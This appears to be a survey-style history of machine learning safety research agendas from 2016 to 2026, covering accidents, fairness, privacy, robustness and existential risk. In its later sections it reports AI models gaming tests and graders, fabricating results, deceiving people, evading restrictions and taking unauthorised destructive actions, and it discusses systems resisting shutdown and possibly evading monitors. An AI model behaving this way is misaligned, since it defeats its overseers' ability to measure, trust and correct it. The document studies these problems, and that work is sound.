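# Broad machine learning safety agendas: robustness, ethics and catastrophic risk under one heading, 2016 to 2026

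## Terms, and the state of the field before 2016

Machine learning (ML) is the branch of artificial intelligence in which programs derive their behaviour from data instead of from rules written by a programmer. Machine learning safety is the study of how such programs cause harm and how to prevent it. Researchers disagree about how much the name should cover. Since 2016 several groups have published research agendas, documents that name the problems a field should work on and suggest how to start. Some are very broad. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper, Mindermann, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) covers image-based child abuse, cyberattacks and loss of human control over AI. Others are narrower. Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016) wrote that they strongly supported work on fairness and privacy, but they limited *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* to accidents,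 meaning unintended and harmful behaviour that arises from poor design.

The recurring questions in this history are whether robustness, ethics and catastrophic risk belong together, and which of them machine learning researchers took up. The answers depend on what these terms mean.

### The basic terms, in one hospital

In the mid-1990s, a large research project tested ML methods for predicting which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the rest at home. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes the project, which came close to putting such a model into use.

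The project's most accurate models were neural networks, but they lacked explainability, the degree to which a person can see why a model gives the output it gives. On one dataset the networks reached an AUC of 0.86, against 0.77 for logistic regression, a much simpler method that adds up weighted features. (AUC is the chance that a model scores a random patient who died above a random patient who survived.) The researchers still did not use the networks on patients. A cruder system, built from readable rules, had learned that asthma lowers the risk of dying from pneumonia. The pattern was real because hospitals sent asthmatics with pneumonia straight to intensive care, which worked so well that they died less often than other patients. A model that used the pattern to decide admissions would have sent asthmatics home. The researchers could correct this error in logistic regression by changing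 one weight. They also knew how to repair it in the networks, but they could not find out how many similar errors the networks contained.

An explainable model can be as accurate as one that is hard to read, at least on data like these. Caruana and colleagues later used records from the same project to train a readable model, which shows the effect of each feature as a curve. It scored 0.857, slightly above logistic regression (0.843) and random forests (0.846), which are hard to read. The asthma pattern appeared again, as did two other suspicious patterns in which chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain seemed to lower the risk.

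The asthma error is also a failure of alignment. Alignment means making a system pursue the goals and values people intend. The designers wanted to know which patients would be in danger without a hospital bed, but the data recorded which patients died after receiving whatever care the hospital gave. More data of the same kind would not have helped, because the model already predicted those deaths fairly well.

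Fairness concerns how a model treats different groups of people. *Evaluating Algorithmic Bias in 30-Day Hospital Readmission Models* defines algorithmic bias, the absence of fairness, as differences in a model's results or performance that may lead to different allocation or outcomes between subgroups. The best-known hospital case is a study by Obermeyer and colleagues of an algorithm that selected patients for extra care. Its designers used future health costs as a stand-in for future health needs. Because Black patients had less access to care, they cost less, and the algorithm rated them as healthier than they were. Correcting this would have raised Black patients' share of the extra help from 17.7% to 46.5%, according to *Ethical Issues of Digital Twins for Personalized Health Care Service*. The figures come from one algorithm at one academic medical centre, as *AI health literacy as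 a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* notes, so they do not measure how common the problem is.

*A bias evaluation checklist for predictive models and its pilot application* uses the term label bias for this kind of error, in which a biased proxy replaces the quantity the designers wanted to predict. The asthma error also fits this description. The cost case can correctly be classified as either a fairness problem or an alignment problem.

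Calibration is a narrower, statistical property. A model is calibrated if P(death | predicted risk = p) = p for every value of p that it gives, so that about 10% of the patients given a 10% risk of death die. In the pneumonia data, 10.86% of patients died, so a model that gave every patient that risk would be calibrated but useless for deciding whom to treat first. A model may also rank patients perfectly and still overstate every risk, which matters if the hospital admits everyone above a fixed risk threshold. AUC does not detect this error because it depends only on the ranking.

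Privacy concerns what a system reveals about individuals. Each record in the pneumonia data held 46 features, including cancer, a history of seizures and admission from a nursing home. If a model has memorised unusual records, an outsider who can query the model may be able to work out that a neighbour was in the data, and perhaps which illness they had.

Robustness means continuing to work under attack, on unusual inputs or in conditions unlike those of training. In the same dataset, 91% of patients had a heart rate of zero, a code for "normal or not measured", and no recorded heart rate was between 40 and 120. If the hospital then bought software that entered a healthy pulse as 72, this small change would give the model, for most patients, a number from a range in which it had no training examples. Researchers use the term "distribution shift" for such a difference between training data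 and data in use. An attacker could also exploit the model, for example by altering a few entries in a record to move a patient up the queue.

*Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026), a survey of AI systems that plan and act, separates two terms that people often confuse: safety is about not causing harm, and robustness is about staying reliable in poor conditions. Robustness is often necessary for safety but does not guarantee it. For example, a model that ranked asthmatics as low-risk in every hospital and under every attack would be robust but dangerous.

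Catastrophic risk is the risk of harm on the scale of a society or larger, and existential risk is the part of it that involves permanently ending or curtailing humanity's future. One hospital's queue can't produce a catastrophe, but a whole country's hospitals might come closer if they all ran the same model and it failed everywhere in the first week of an epidemic. Most writers on existential risk, however, are concerned with a machine that makes its own plans and would act to stop the doctors from switching it off.

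### Separate beginnings

Each of these concerns had its own literature before anyone put them on one list. Research on fairness drew largely on law. In 1971 the US Supreme Court held, in *Griggs v. Duke Power*, that a hiring test could be illegal if it shut out Black applicants disproportionately and had no demonstrable relation to the job, whatever the employer intended. In the late 2000s computer scientists began to turn such ideas into formal conditions on algorithms. The wider research community now called AI ethics also drew on critical theory and the social study of science (Roytburg and Miller, 2025, *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*).

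Privacy research grew up around databases. In 2000 Agrawal and Srikant showed how to train a classifier on records to which each person had added random noise. In 2006 Cynthia Dwork and colleagues published the definition that became standard, differential privacy. Take any two datasets D and D′ that differ in one person's record. A randomised procedure M is ε-differentially private if, for every set S of possible outputs,

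Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(D′) ∈ S].

With a small ε, somebody who inspects the hospital's finished model learns almost nothing about whether a given patient's record went into it.

Adversarial examples are a topic in computer security, where researchers in the early 2000s studied how spammers reword messages to get past a filter that learns from data. In 2013 Christian Szegedy and colleagues found that they could compute a change to an image, too small for a person to notice, that made a neural network classifier give the image a different label. Much of the later work on robustness started from that result.

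Safe exploration comes from reinforcement learning, in which a program (an "agent") learns by trial and error from rewards. Some errors are irreversible. A hospital model that learned this way would have to send some patients home to find out what happened to them. In 2012 Moldovan and Abbeel proposed restricting the agent to actions from which it could, with high probability, return to where it had been. By 2016, as Amodei and colleagues noted, safe exploration and distribution shift each had a sizable literature. Much less had been written about objectives that designers had specified wrongly.

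The literature on superintelligence, meaning machines far more capable than people, is older than most of this work and had little contact with it. In the mid-1960s the mathematician I. J. Good argued that a machine better than people at every intellectual task could design still better machines and set off an "intelligence explosion". *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, a 2020 agenda, includes his article on its reading list, along with Eliezer Yudkowsky's essay on AI as a factor in global risk. Much of the work on superintelligence came from small institutes outside ML, such as Yudkowsky's Machine Intelligence Research Institute and the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford, whose director, the philosopher Nick Bostrom, published the book *Superintelligence* in 2014. AI researchers were wary, and a 2008–09 panel of the Association for the Advancement of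 Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) reported overall scepticism about an intelligence explosion, though its members wanted more research on understanding and verifying the behaviour of complex systems.

### The 2015 letter and its priorities

In January 2015 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit organisation concerned with existential risks, held a conference on AI in Puerto Rico. An open letter followed within days. By 11 January it had over 70 signatories from AI and AI safety research, according to *Open Letter for Robust AI Research* (2015), from the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) in Cambridge. The letter, the Future of Life Institute's *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015), is short and mild. It calls for research on making AI robust and beneficial, and says that "our AI systems must do what we want them to do". The signatories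 included Geoffrey Hinton, Yann LeCun, Yoshua Bengio and all three founders of DeepMind, as well as Bostrom and Yudkowsky.

The letter came with a longer document of the same title, *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (Russell, Dewey and Tegmark, 2016), the first broad list of the kind that later agendas would draw up. The article, which *AI Magazine* had already printed in 2015, divided the work into short-term and long-term priorities. A rough count of the words under each heading shows which kind received more emphasis.

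| Heading | Short-term | Long-term |
|---|---|---|
| Economic impact | 450 | none |
| Law and ethics | 580 | none |
| Verification | 490 | 320 |
| Validity | 390 | 590 |
| Security | 250 | 250 |
| Control | 125 | 680 |

Including introductory paragraphs, the total is about 4,480 words, and the long-term part makes up about 45% of it. The part on law and ethics makes up 13% and covers liability for self-driving cars, autonomous weapons, professional ethics, privacy (about 60 words) and machine ethics (about 45), the study of how to make systems represent moral considerations and act on them. Russell and colleagues briefly return to machine ethics under validity, where they discuss how much computation ethical rules require. Neither fairness nor explainability has a heading. The closest passage to fairness is a remark in the part on jobs that the gains and losses from automation may fall unequally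 by race, class and gender.

Verification concerns whether the engineers built the system right, and validity concerns whether they built the right system. Russell and colleagues make the distinction precise by giving a proof about a system the form "if the environment satisfies assumptions φ, then the behaviour satisfies requirements ψ". A system with a flawless proof can still do harm in two ways. The assumption φ may be false in the real world, as when the hospital's new software starts to record normal heart rates. Or ψ may be the wrong requirement, as with a ranking by deaths after treatment. Their example is a robot vacuum cleaner whose task is to clean up as much dirt as possible, so it dumps its dirt on the floor and cleans it up again. The scheme thus covers both distribution shift and misalignment.

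The coverage of security is less unified. The short-term part covers software bugs, intrusion detection and malware, but not adversarial examples. The long-term part adds "containers", which are closed environments for systems that might behave badly outside them.

The short-term and long-term problems under "control" have little in common, and progress on the first would not obviously help with the second. The short-term problem is how a self-driving car hands the wheel back to its driver. The long-term problem is that a system which picks the best actions for a task has a reason to avoid anything that would stop it from finishing, including being switched off or given a new task. Russell and colleagues call a system without this tendency corrigible, and they suggest looking for utility functions (numerical scores of how good each outcome is) that would produce one.

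### Two tests

A framing is a claim that several problems form one field. It is coherent if those problems share definitions, methods or people. The scheme of φ and ψ does well on shared definitions. Grouping problems by shared methods can produce unexpected categories. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* groups safety with robustness because the same defences serve both, and privacy with security because both rely on access policies, encryption and monitoring. As for people, Roytburg and Miller found that over four-fifths of collaborations in their sample of conference papers from 2020 to 2025 stayed within either safety or ethics.

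Researchers have taken up part of an agenda if people outside its authors' circle publish on it, teach it or fund it. Signing the letter is not enough, because its more than 11,000 signatures show goodwill but are little evidence of what the signatories went on to study. Money is better evidence if it comes from outside that circle. On 15 January 2015 Elon Musk, who had signed the letter, gave $10 million for research grants in support of it, as the campaign group Stop Killer Robots reported at the time. The Future of Life Institute was to administer the grants, and its president, Max Tegmark, was one of the three people who wrote the priorities, so the gift by itself does not show outside uptake. Two graduate students who signed the letter, Jacob Steinhardt and Paul Christiano, were among the six people who wrote *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* the following year, so that paper is only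 partly independent evidence that the priorities had reached new people.

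## Concrete Problems in AI Safety (2016) and its five accident problems

Six researchers from Google Brain, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley released *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* in June 2016. Dario Amodei, one of its two lead authors and later a co-founder of Anthropic, had found earlier research on how ML systems go wrong scattered across largely unconnected literatures, and much of it predated the recent advances in neural networks. He wanted to review this work and set out what to do next in one document. He gave this account in a conversation with Seth Baum of the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, an interview that Conn (2016) published in *Transcript*.

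Amodei and colleagues sorted accidents by where in the design process something went wrong. A designer may choose the wrong objective function, the formula that scores how well the system is doing. The right objective may be impractical to evaluate often. Or a system with a good objective may still do harm while it learns, or because it learned from too little or badly chosen data. They grouped their five problems under these three headings and illustrated each problem with an imaginary office-cleaning robot.

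| What went wrong | Problem | The cleaning robot |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong objective | Negative side effects | Knocks over a vase because that is the quickest way across the room |
| Wrong objective | Reward hacking | Gets its reward for seeing no mess by switching off its camera |
| Objective too costly to evaluate | Scalable oversight | Has to tell a stray sweet wrapper from a stray phone without asking the staff each time |
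| Bad behaviour during learning | Safe exploration | Tries out a wet mop on an electrical socket |
| Bad behaviour during learning | Distribution shift | Uses factory-strength chemicals in an office |

The remedy depends on the category of problem. More data may help with distribution shift, but a system with the wrong objective would do harm even with unlimited data and perfect learning. The pneumonia model that rated asthmatics as low-risk failed because it had the wrong objective.

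### Side effects

Suppose a designer rewards a robot only for moving a box across a room. The reward formula doesn't mention the vase in the way, so the robot loses nothing by breaking it. The designer could add a penalty for broken vases, but would also need penalties for harming the room's sockets, walls and people. Amodei and colleagues looked for a general penalty instead, reasoning that damage is much the same whatever the task, since a painting robot should also avoid knocking over furniture.

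The simplest penalty applies to any difference between the present state of the room, s_t, and its state at the start, s_0:

reward = task reward − λ · d(s_t, s_0)

Here d measures the distance between two states, and λ sets how heavily a change is penalized. If the robot now loses 3 points for breaking the vase and 1 point for the time a detour takes, it goes round. But the formula penalizes a change regardless of who caused it. If a colleague sets out five mugs for a meeting and each adds one point to the penalty, the robot can win back five points by returning them to the cupboard. An agent with this penalty would resist any change caused by other people or natural events.

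A better version compares the room with what it would have been if the robot had been passive:

penalty = λ · d(s_t, s_t^null)

The state s_t^null is the one that a policy π_null would have produced. Under that policy the robot might, for example, never move its motors. The mugs now appear in both states and cancel out. But "passive" is hard to define, because a robot that stops its motors while carrying a heavy box will drop it. Designers could use a safe but clumsy policy as the baseline and let the robot improve on it, but someone would have to supply such a policy for every new job. In 2018 Victoria Krakovna and colleagues at DeepMind described another flaw. A robot rewarded for taking a vase off a conveyor belt can reduce its penalty by putting the vase back afterwards, because without the robot the vase would have fallen off the end and broken.

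Both penalties also depend on how the designer describes the room. A spinning fan counts as constantly changing if the description includes the angle of each blade, but as unchanging if it includes only whether the fan is on.

Amodei and colleagues also considered penalizing the power to do damage, which would discourage the robot from carrying a bucket of water into a room full of electronics. Empowerment, an existing measure of something similar, is the maximum mutual information between an agent's possible actions and the future state of its surroundings. Roughly, it measures how precisely the agent's choices determine what happens, rather than how large the effects are. A button that cuts the power to a million homes adds only one bit, since the agent can either press it or not. A bystander who writes down everything the agent does raises the agent's empowerment to the maximum, though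 the effect on the world is tiny. Penalizing empowerment could even lead an agent to smash the vase immediately, to remove the option of breaking it later.

### Reward hacking and the cost of checking

Reward hacking means scoring well in a way that defeats the purpose of the score. In an early case, an evolutionary algorithm, which improves designs by random variation and selection, was given the task of producing a circuit that kept time. It produced a radio that picked up regular signals from a nearby computer. Amodei and colleagues argued that such results have general causes, beyond careless design, that ML researchers can study.

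One cause of reward hacking is that the robot sees only part of the office, so its reward has to depend on what it sees. Another is Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target. A robot that uses a lot of bleach is usually cleaning a lot, but if the designer rewards it for using bleach, it may pour the bleach down the drain. Feedback can have a similar effect. An advertising system that shows popular advertisements in larger type makes them more popular still, until clicks are a poor measure of which ones are useful. Finally, some physical device has to compute the reward, and an agent with enough freedom could tamper with it.

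The proposed defences all had gaps. Capping the reward prevents extreme strategies but wouldn't stop a robot from closing its eyes. Designers could isolate the agent from its reward signal in a sandbox, a closed computing environment, but they can't expect to catch every bug. They could also plant loopholes as trip wires that alert them when the agent uses one, but a sufficiently capable agent might recognise them and do its damage elsewhere.

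Scalable oversight concerns undisputed objectives that take too long to evaluate on every training example, such as how happy the user would be with the office after inspecting it for several hours. The designer therefore uses quicker signals such as visible dirt, which are easier to hack. Amodei and colleagues suggested showing the agent its true reward on only a fraction of its attempts, 10% in one proposed experiment, and having it learn which of the quicker signals predict that reward. Sweeping dirt under the rug would then be a bad strategy, because visible dirt would stop predicting the true reward.

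Engineers often handled safe exploration by hand-coding rules, such as one that made a robot helicopter climb whenever it came too close to the ground. That works if the designers know every danger in advance, which is unlikely for an agent that runs a power grid. The alternatives included practicing in simulation, learning from expert demonstrations, and exploring freely only where even the worst action leaves time for a rescue.

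### Distribution shift and the arithmetic of unfairness

Amodei and colleagues write p_0 for the distribution of the training data and p* for the distribution of the data in use. They ask two things of a model: that it often performs well on p*, and that it detects when it is performing badly. An engineer usually has plenty of labelled examples from p_0 and few or none from p*. It is still possible to estimate the error rate in the new setting by giving each training example x the weight

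w(x) = p*(x) / p_0(x).

Suppose that 90% of the robot's training examples come from factories and 10% from offices, while its buyers use it in the opposite proportions. It picks the wrong cleaning product 2% of the time in factories and 20% of the time in offices. On test data with the same mix as the training data, its error is

0.9 × 2% + 0.1 × 20% = 3.8%.

In use, its error is

0.1 × 2% + 0.9 × 20% = 18.2%.

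In a test on 1,000 rooms, the robot makes 18 errors in 900 factory rooms and 20 errors in 100 office rooms. Weighting these results gives an estimate of how many errors the same robot would make if 10% of the rooms were in factories and 90% were in offices. Each factory example gets a weight of 0.1/0.9, or one-ninth, and each office example gets 0.9/0.1, or nine. The errors then count as 2 and 180, for a total of 182 per 1,000 rooms.

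The estimate is fragile because every office error counts nine times. If the test had included 24 office errors instead of 20, an ordinary chance variation, the estimate would have been 21.8%. If the training data had included no offices, calculating the weight would have required dividing by zero. The method also assumes covariate shift, meaning that the right answer for a given input stays the same (p_0(y|x) = p*(y|x)). This may be false. A brown puddle is probably oil in a factory and coffee in an office, but a close-up photograph of it looks the same in both. Nobody can test the assumption without labels from the offices. Amodei and colleagues saw this as a particular problem for safety because the model could fail silently.

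The same problem can arise with two groups of people instead of factories and offices. Suppose a company trains a speech recogniser on recordings in which 90% of speakers have one accent and 10% have another, and the error rates are again 2% for the first group and 20% for the second. The company can truthfully advertise an average error rate of 3.8%, although the rate for the second group is ten times that for the first. In a town where 90% of people belong to the second group, the average is 18.2%.

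So the same sum describes both a robustness failure and an unfair product. An engineer worried about distribution shift has a problem when the mix changes, but the second group has one from the start, whether or not the mix changes. Weighting the test results shows this gap but doesn't close it. Retraining with the weights may help, as may group-robust training, a later method that minimises the error of the worst-off group.

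Amodei came close to making this connection. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* proposes noisy and accented speech as a test case for distribution shift. In the interview with Baum, he also attributed an error in Google's photo software, which had labelled Black people as gorillas, to distribution shift. He said that the training photographs were mostly of white people, and that the software should have detected the unfamiliar input and responded cautiously. That would have prevented the insult, but the product would still have been unfair, because software that declines to label photographs of Black people gives them a worse service.

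### The topics set aside

Despite this overlap, fairness is not one of the five problems. Amodei and colleagues endorse work on it in their introduction, along with privacy, security, economics and policy, but return to these topics only in Section 8, near the end, where they list related problems in safety. They give one question and some references for each topic on the list.

Privacy is about protecting people when ML uses sensitive sources such as medical data (two references cited), and fairness is about making sure systems don't discriminate (six). Security covers what an attacker can do to an ML system (six), and abuse covers the use of ML to attack people (one). Transparency is about understanding what complicated systems are doing (four), and policy is about predicting and responding to economic and social consequences (four). Amodei and colleagues wrote that research on these topics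 had "both urgency and great promise" and often overlapped with work on accidents, but that a thorough overview was beyond their scope.

This was a division of labour, and Amodei defended it as such. He told Baum that he was also interested in fairness and economic effects, that research depends on specialisation, and that he had met nobody who thought these subjects unworthy of study. The 2016 agenda divides the field by kind of harm more than by mathematics, so some techniques appear on both sides. "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" discusses adversarial examples, a security topic, under reward hacking, because an agent that finds an input to which a learned reward function gives an absurdly high score has attacked that function. It also suggests training a model so that it cannot detect certain variables, such as how its reward arises. Fairness researchers use the same technique to stop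 a model from inferring a person's race or sex.

### Safety without superintelligence

Amodei and colleagues also kept superintelligence out of the agenda, although much of the public debate about AI accidents had concerned superintelligent machines with badly chosen objectives. They thought such scenarios were unnecessary for discussing accidents productively and led to imprecise speculation. Olah (2016), in *Bringing Precision to the AI Safety Discussion*, Google's announcement of the agenda, called most earlier discussion "very hypothetical and speculative". He described the five problems as "minor issues today" that would matter for future systems.

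Amodei had read Bostrom and Yudkowsky and found them thought-provoking, but he mainly wanted problems he could test. A researcher who expects a certain fault can build a system, see which part of the fault appears, and try again. He saw the long-term worries as part of the same subject, and said that something like Bostrom's scenarios could follow if a system more powerful than people had the same faults.

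This reasoning has a weakness, because experimenters can learn only from faults they can see and survive, and a system capable enough to avoid a trip wire might show few faults in testing. Amodei and colleagues acknowledged the difficulty with trip wires but did not discuss what it meant for their approach overall.

The framing won approval from people who disagreed about superintelligence. Oren Etzioni, an AI researcher and vocal critic of long-term worries, told a journalist, "These are the right people asking the right questions." The Machine Intelligence Research Institute called the agenda "very promising" in its newsletter. The funder Open Philanthropy recommended it to anyone who wanted to know how tractable the risks from advanced AI were, or what research it most wanted to fund. Open Philanthropy also disclosed that four of the six authors were its friends and technical advisors.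 Etzioni's remark is therefore stronger evidence of uptake than the other two endorsements, though it doesn't show that researchers were working on the problems.

### The objection from real accidents

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited* (Raji and Dobbe, 2024) compared three of the five problems with real failures from before 2020. They wrote it at New York University's AI Now Institute, which studies the social effects of AI.

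For safe exploration they chose cars that companies were in effect testing on public roads. In March 2018 an Uber test car killed a woman in Tempe, Arizona. The software failed to identify a pedestrian crossing outside a crosswalk, and the human operator was looking at a phone. Uber's managers could monitor operators' behavior but rarely did, and the US National Transportation Safety Board blamed an "inadequate safety culture". In the other case, a Tesla in Florida drove into a truck in May 2016 because its software did not distinguish the truck's white side from the sky. The driver could have taken over, since the car had the kind of override that theorists of safely interruptible agents recommend. The Board named overreliance on automation among the main causes.

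Raji and Dobbe's example of a side effect is the Netflix Prize, a contest to improve the company's film recommendations. Netflix released records of what its subscribers had watched, and some sued over the exposure of private information. The harm came from a decision that benefited the company, not from a robot knocking something over. They also add the harms of building a model, such as badly paid work labelling disturbing images, or the collection of millions of faces for facial recognition.

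A cancer-treatment adviser based on IBM's Watson has been used to illustrate the problem of scalable oversight. A Houston hospital spent $62 million on it over five years. Privacy law prevented the use of patient records, so the system learned from medical guidelines and journal articles as a proxy. Regulators then approved a new cancer drug based on results from 55 patients, four of whom had lung cancer, and doctors revised the guidelines for lung cancer. Four cases were too few to change Watson's recommendations. The hospital closed the project before any doctor trusted the tool enough to use it on patients.

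Raji and Dobbe conclude that the 2016 taxonomy focuses too much on the developer's control over rewards and training. It assumes a well-meaning designer and treats an accident as a departure from what the designer intended. In their view, it therefore overlooks engineering practice, the organisations that operate a system, and the people who are harmed without having any say. The car crashes support their view well, because both cars had a safety mechanism that the people who were supposed to use it did not use.

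A defender of the agenda can reply that the software failed too. Raji and Dobbe left distribution shift and reward hacking out of their comparison, but a pedestrian outside a crosswalk and a white truck against a bright sky both look like cases of distribution shift. A car that had detected its own uncertainty might have braked whatever the driver was doing. Improving the safety culture is good advice for Uber, but it doesn't give an ML researcher a technical problem to work on. Amodei and colleagues also never claimed that technical methods were enough. They wrote that good methods against side effects would not replace extensive testing or careful thought about how each system might fail.

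Williams and Yampolskiy (2021) show in *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures* that the 2016 problems can be combined with normal accident theory, which holds that complex systems with tightly connected parts will eventually fail in ways their operators do not understand. They judged that only eight of 92 incidents in a public database involved malicious intent. Accidents therefore outnumber malicious incidents, at least among reported cases, though the count doesn't show how often the fault lay with the software rather than with management.

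The reply works for the cars but not for Netflix, which released the data on purpose. The release was therefore not an accident as "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" uses the term. None of the paper's five problems would have led a researcher to this case, but privacy, which the paper lists in Section 8, would have.

### The five problems after 2016

Amodei and colleagues proposed small first experiments, such as moving a block through a room with randomly placed vases. OpenAI's *Concrete AI safety problems* (2016) reported on the day the paper was released that some of the problems were already being integrated into OpenAI Gym, its collection of practice environments for reinforcement learning. In 2017 Jan Leike and colleagues at DeepMind released AI Safety Gridworlds, a set of tiny mazes with tests for side effects, reward hacking, safe exploration and distribution shift.

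Research on scalable oversight reached a mass-market product before research on the other four problems did. In 2017, Paul Christiano, Amodei and others trained programs to play Atari games and control simulated robots by asking people which of two short clips of the programs' behavior looked better. People gave feedback on less than 1% of what the programs did. OpenAI later used this method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, to train ChatGPT.

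By 2026 side effects were a practical problem for companies selling agents, which are language models that can run programs, change files and send messages. *VeriHarm-Bench* (2026) uses the term "harmful success" for a version of the vase problem in which a coding agent finishes a harmless task but deletes unrelated files or weakens access controls along the way. The user sees a completed task and may not look further. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) measured unauthorised actions, such as writing to the wrong recipient, in 201 email, calendar and ticket tasks. They occurred in 15.2% of 2,211 runs across 11 models. The rate was 38.8% when the request was ambiguous and averaged 8.4% otherwise. Even models that completed a similar share of tasks differed in their violation rates by a factor of up to 4.7.

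The concentration in ambiguous tasks suggests that side effects and scalable oversight are hard to separate in practice. An agent given an unclear request, like the robot that finds a stray phone, has to decide whether asking a question is worth interrupting someone.

These tasks were designed to elicit this behavior, so the percentages are not rates for ordinary use. *What Breaks When LLMs Code?* (2026) classified user-reported failures of coding assistants and found that 75.1% degraded a system, 31.1% destroyed data and 18.5% involved a breach. Developers now train models to avoid such damage. OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model from February 2026, lists avoiding data-destructive actions among its model-specific safety measures. This is closer to penalizing each kind of damage separately than to the general penalty for side effects that Amodei and colleagues were looking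 for.

Reward hacking has spread even further. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) tested 13 models from 2024 and 2025 on multi-step tasks that could be done honestly or through shortcuts. In one run, extracting data from a log honestly took about eight steps, but the model found the grader's answer file and copied it in two. Exploit rates ranged from 0% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 13.9% for DeepSeek-R1-Zero. DeepSeek-V3, which has the same architecture and initial training as R1-Zero, exploited shortcuts in 0.6% of runs. The main difference is that R1-Zero's later training relied on reinforcement learning, so its higher rate is consistent with the 2016 analysis. But the rest of the two models' later training also differed, so the comparison does not isolate the cause.

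The remedies of 2016 held up reasonably well in these tests. Thaman's monitor recorded every attempt to read the grader's files, much like a trip wire. Closing off the shortcuts, the kind of "careful engineering" Amodei and colleagues recommended, reduced exploits by 87.7% without lowering the success rate, but it may leave the tendency to exploit in place. Gui (2026), in *Coding or Cheating?*, gave newer coding models 20 difficult tasks and made sure that the answers were unavailable. Nearly every model searched for them anyway instead of working out a solution, mostly on the hardest tasks. Gui attributes this to a habit learned in training environments that did leak answers. If so, this is also a case of distribution shift, since the models carried a strategy from a setting where it worked into one where it didn't.

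Cheating now makes it harder to measure what AI systems can do. In June, METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates advanced models, tried to measure the 50% time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which is the length of task, measured by how long it takes people, that the model completes half the time. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, the test used over 100 coding tasks that take people between a few minutes and a day. METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task forbids. It detected more cheating from GPT-5.6 Sol than from any other public model it had tested with the same standard setup.

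The estimated time horizon depended almost entirely on how METR scored these attempts. Counting them as failures, which is METR's usual rule, gave about 11.3 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 5 to 40 hours. Discarding them raised the estimate to 71 hours (13 to 11,400), because several of the most informative long tasks then had no data left. Counting them as successes gave over 270 hours. METR considered none of the three estimates robust, and concluded from other benchmark scores and the long-term trend that the model was not far beyond its competitors.

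METR also noted that its prompts and the wording of the tasks can affect how much a model cheats, so the cheating rate is not a fixed property of GPT-5.6 Sol. But the model also behaved this way outside METR's tests. OpenAI acknowledged in its system card that the model had cheated on tasks and fabricated research results, as R&D World reported. OpenAI also told METR about internal incidents in which the model had tried to deceive people or get round restrictions.

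METR was somewhat reassured that the model misbehaved so openly, because this suggested that OpenAI would also notice something worse. It said it could become more worried about a future model that misbehaved much less, since that model might have learned to evade detection.

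## Agendas of 2018 to 2020, from specification and robustness to human extinction

After the five accident problems were published in 2016, researchers at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory in London, developed a classification in two steps, intending it to cover all of technical AI safety.

*AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) took the first step by introducing a set of test mazes, each with two scores. The agent learned from a reward function, R, while a hidden performance function, R*, measured what the designers wanted. If R and R* differ, the agent can earn a perfect reward and still do harm, which is a specification problem. If they are the same and the agent still does badly, it has a robustness problem. The pneumonia model had a specification problem. A model with the right target would have a robustness problem if it failed after the hospital changed its software.

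In September 2018 Pedro Ortega, Vishal Maini and the DeepMind safety team added a third category, assurance, in the first post on the team's new blog. The announcement, Vika (2018), *New DeepMind AI Safety Research Blog*, quotes their view that the three areas covered a wide enough spectrum to be useful, though they expected to revise the categories. Ortega and Maini also divided specification into three types. The ideal specification is what the designers want, the design specification is what they write down, and the revealed specification is what the system pursues in practice.

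*Safe Machine Learning*, a 2019 workshop at ICLR, one of the main ML conferences, adopted the three categories. It described specification as defining the system's purpose, robustness as designing the system to withstand perturbations, and assurance as monitoring, understanding and controlling the system's activity before and during operation. The workshop sorted eleven topics under these headings.

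| Category | Topics |
|---|---|
| Specification | Reward hacking, side effects, fairness |
| Robustness | Adaptation to change, verification, worst-case robustness, safe exploration |
| Assurance | Interpretability, monitoring, privacy, interruptibility |

Four of the five problems from 2016 reappear here, with distribution shift under "adaptation", but scalable oversight has no entry. Fairness and privacy, which Amodei and colleagues had set aside, are now included. The workshop chose where to put them, so their positions don't show where the DeepMind team would have put them, though Ortega and Maini had already put interpretability under assurance.

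Fairness fits under specification when the designers choose a biased target, as with the algorithm that used health costs as a proxy for health needs. But the workshop's entry on fairness also mentions sampling bias, and a speech recogniser that fails on an accent that was rare in its training data looks more like a robustness problem. Privacy fits under assurance even less well. Differential privacy is a condition that a training procedure must satisfy, so it belongs under specification, and only checking for leaks is assurance. A hospital has to specify what it means by fair treatment, make sure the model still provides it when the patients change, and check that it does. The three categories describe kinds of engineering work, whereas the 2016 agenda had mostly divided the field by kind of harm. Dividing it by kind of work made it easier to include fairness and privacy, since both need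 all three.

CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, later grouped safety problems in the same way. A second DeepMind agenda, *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018), focuses on specification. It assumes that a system can learn its users' intentions from data accurately enough, much as an image classifier learns to tell cats from dogs without anyone writing down the difference. Researchers call this preference learning.

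### Prepotent AI

In 2020, Andrew Critch, of the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) at Berkeley, and David Krueger, of the Mila institute in Montreal, wrote *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, which describes 29 research directions, most with a passage on how the work could backfire. They wrote that they knew of no existing technical research agenda that discussed existential risk from AI explicitly and at length. One reason they gave was that most of the relevant work also applies to smaller problems, so researchers explain it in terms of those problems. Another was that computer scientists rarely wrote about the harm their work could do.

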